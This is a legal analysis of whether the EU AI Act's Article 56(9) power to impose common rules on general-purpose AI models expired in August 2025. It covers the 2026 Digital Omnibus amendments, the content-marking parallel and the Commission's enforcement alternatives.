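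No court has ruled on the question. *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) says the commentary, launched in April 2026, aims to set out the strongest arguments for competing interpretations of the Act. Zlatko Grigorov and Ludivine Stewart wrote its chapter on Article 56, which *Regulating AI Agents* cites. The arguments below are inferences from the Act's wording, purpose and history, not official positions.

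### The wording

The grammar of the article favours the broad reading. The date is in the first "if" clause, and the second "if" starts a new clause. If the legislators had wanted the date to cover both conditions, they could have left out the second "if".

Recital 117 provides the best textual argument for the narrow reading. It has a single "if", followed by the time limit and then both conditions, so the time limit naturally covers both. A court could use the recital to resolve the ambiguity in the article.

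However, the recital sets the time limit at the moment when the Act "becomes applicable", a phrase left over from an earlier draft. The legislators replaced the phrase in the article but not in the recital, so the recital is weaker evidence of what they meant by the final text. Even if the phrase refers to the Act's general date of application, the recital would not help the Commission today, because that date, 2 August 2026, has passed.

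The narrow reading also leads to results that the legislators are unlikely to have wanted. The AI Office and the AI Board published their assessments on 1 August 2025, one day before the deadline. If they had needed three more days and then found the code inadequate, the Commission would have had no power to replace it. If the experts had finished the code on 2 August, the AI Office would have had to assess it the same day.

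The condition in the clause is the AI Office's finding that the code is inadequate, not the quality of the code's text. A defender of the narrow reading could argue that only the text had to be inadequate by 2 August and that the finding could come later, but this fits the clause badly.

### Purpose and the duty to monitor codes

The narrow reading makes sense if the fallback was only meant to get the new regime started. Providers needed something to work from when their duties began, and from 1 August 2025 they had an adequate code. Signatories could also rely less on the code if the power were permanent, because the Commission could later change its assessment and impose binding rules.

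The duties in Articles 53 and 55 did not end in August 2025, and providers still need to know what those duties require. A code that became inadequate in 2027 would leave the same gap in guidance as one that was inadequate from the start. This favours the broad reading, under which the power can still be used.

Article 56(6) also requires regular monitoring of whether codes achieve their objectives. On the broad reading, the Commission can adopt common rules if they don't. Monitoring would still be useful without that power, because the AI Office can encourage the "review and adaptation" of codes, as stated in Recital 116.

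The duty to monitor gives the broad reading only limited support, because Article 56(9) depends on an assessment of whether a code covers the obligations, and the word "regularly" in paragraph 6 applies to monitoring, not to that assessment. A critical monitoring report would therefore not be enough to revive the power. The Commission would have to assess the code's coverage again and publish a negative result. Paragraph 6 does not prevent this, and because it refers to "codes" in the plural, the Commission would also have to assess any new code.

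### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU had a chance to settle the question in 2026 with the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council approved the law on 29 June, more than ten months after the date in Article 56(9). The table compares the 2024 Act with the original proposal (European Commission, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2025) and the adopted law (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

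| Subject | 2024 Act | Proposal, November 2025 | Adopted law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses a code for general-purpose models (Article 56(6)) | AI Office and AI Board | Commission, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion | Same as the proposal |
| General validity for such a code (Article 56(6)) | Commission may grant it | Commission meant to remove it, but the draft left the sentence in place | Removed |
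| Common rules for general-purpose models (Article 56(9)) | Yes, with the August 2025 date | No change | No change |
| Review of a code on marking AI-generated content (Article 50(7)) | Commission may approve it by implementing act | Commission may assess it against the marking duty | Commission must assess it against the marking and labelling duties |
| Common rules on marking AI-generated content (Article 50(7)) | Yes, with no date | Kept | Kept |

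The Commission said in its explanatory memorandum that the amendment would remove the power to give codes general validity. But the proposal mistakenly replaced only the first subparagraph of Article 56(6), and the power was in the second. The adopted law replaces the whole paragraph.

The European Commission gave simplification as its reason, saying that the EU should adopt harmonised conditions by implementing act "only where strictly necessary". In recital 41 of the adopted law, the legislators added that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so the Commission does not need to approve them by implementing act. Neither set of recitals mentions Article 56(9).

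Article 56(9) still refers to the AI Office's assessment under paragraph 6, although the Commission now makes that assessment in its own name. This should not stop the second condition from arising, because Article 3(47) equates the AI Office with the Commission, though a provider might argue otherwise. If anything, the clause is now more coherent, since the Commission no longer shares the assessment with the Board.

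The outdated reference to the AI Office is probably an oversight, because the amendment left other inconsistencies. Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, still mentions an "approved code of practice", although the procedure for approving one is gone. Recital 41 cites Article 54(2), which concerns providers' representatives in the EU, but the intended reference must be Article 55(2).

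### The comparison with content marking

The power in Article 50(7) is the closest parallel to Article 56(9). It lets the Commission write common rules if a code on marking and labelling AI-generated content proves inadequate, and it has never included a date. The power predates the Omnibus, as Kennedys' *The EU AI Act's draft Code of Practice on marking and labelling* described it before the amendment.

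Supporters of the narrow reading can argue that the legislators knew how to write a power without a date. When the legislators rewrote Article 50(7) in 2026, they could have removed the date from Article 56(9) but did not.

Supporters of the broad reading can draw the opposite conclusion. The legislators wanted to cut back implementing acts but kept common rules as the remedy for an inadequate content-marking code, so they evidently still considered that remedy necessary. If they had thought the matching power for general-purpose models had expired, they could easily have deleted it in the same law, which was meant to simplify the Act.

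The legislators' silence on Article 56(9) is weak evidence either way, because they often leave expired provisions in place. The same paragraph, for example, still requires codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. But the narrow reading has an odd consequence, because the Commission would have a permanent fallback for labels on deepfakes and none for models that could help someone build a biological weapon.

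The first content-marking code has not triggered the power. Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission published the code on 10 June 2026 and that the Commission and the AI Board later found it adequate. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) says the code is voluntary and likely to become an important reference point for showing compliance with Article 50, which requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated output, and visible labels on deepfakes and on some texts about matters of public interest. The labelling duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

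If the Commission later decided that this code was no longer adequate, no date would prevent it from writing common rules. For general-purpose models, the broad reading is better, mainly because of the second "if" and because applying the date to the assessment would produce strange results. But Recital 117 gives an opponent a serious argument, so the Commission could not be sure of winning in court.

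### If a revised code is inadequate

The code is to be reviewed at least every two years, so the first review is due by summer 2027. No revised version appears to have been published by early December 2026.

Suppose experts rewrite the Safety and Security chapter in 2027 and leave out the reporting of serious incidents. Article 55 requires such reports, so the Commission finds that the new code does not cover the obligations. The Commission could propose common rules on the broad reading, but on the narrow reading it could only reject the new text and ask for a better one.

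The Act does not specify what would happen to the 2025 code in the meantime. If the code remained in force and adequate, providers could keep using it and would have little need for common rules. On the broad reading, the Commission might still have the power to write them, but it would struggle to justify doing so to the member states.

A revision that the experts never finished would not trigger the power on either reading, because the condition about an unfinished code applies only to the situation on 2 August 2025. The Commission would have to find the existing code inadequate before using the power.

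### If new models overtake the present code

If the code stayed the same but providers released much more capable models that created unforeseen dangers, the Commission would have to reverse its August 2025 finding before it could adopt common rules. That would be difficult because the test is whether the code "covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. A code can address every obligation and still recommend safeguards that no longer work.

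The code also covers some of the ways models might change. *Regulating AI Agents* lists adaptive learning and collusion with other AI systems among the capabilities and sources of risk that the code covers. To use the power, the Commission would have to show that the code had a real gap, or argue that outdated safeguards do not "cover" a duty to mitigate risk. That argument is reasonable, since a code is meant to help providers comply, but a court might not accept it. The test for content-marking codes is easier to apply to outdated measures, because it depends on whether following the code is "adequate to ensure compliance".

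Even on the narrow reading, a negative finding would mean that signatories could no longer rely on the code to demonstrate compliance. Those with systemic-risk models would have to demonstrate it by other means, as companies that never signed already do. The Commission could replace the code with common rules only on the broad reading. On the narrow reading, it would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a negative finding and press for a revision instead.

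If the Commission wrote common rules, a provider could ask the EU courts to annul them, arguing that the power had expired. It could also raise that argument if the Commission fined it for breaking the rules. Providers might spend years following rules that a court later struck down.

### Enforcement without common rules

The Commission needs common rules less than it did in 2025, because since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act directly for new models. For models already on the market before August 2025, its enforcement powers start a year later (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

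The Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate a model itself. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to reduce that risk, and it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a provider or make the provider's own promises to reduce a risk legally binding. The Commission has these powers whether or not the provider signed the code.

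These powers let the Commission interpret Article 55 case by case. For example, if a provider's tests for biological risks were too weak, the Commission could require better safeguards from that provider. Other providers would probably take notice, but unlike common rules, the decision would not bind them.

The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the model's developer or another company in the same group. The Office can therefore examine both a model and the developer's chatbot that runs on it.

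All this takes staff, and the Commission was short of staff in 2025. In its proposal, the Commission estimated that its new tasks under the Omnibus would need the equivalent of 53 full-time employees, 15 of whom it could move from other work. The adopted law requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources", but the amount depends on the EU's annual budget.

The Commission could seek detailed rules for all providers without relying on Article 56(9) by requesting a harmonised standard and, if that failed, adopting common specifications. The power to adopt them has no expiry date, but this route would be slow and would leave providers more freedom than common rules would. The Commission could also propose an amendment to remove the date from Article 56(9), but Parliament and the Council would have to agree.
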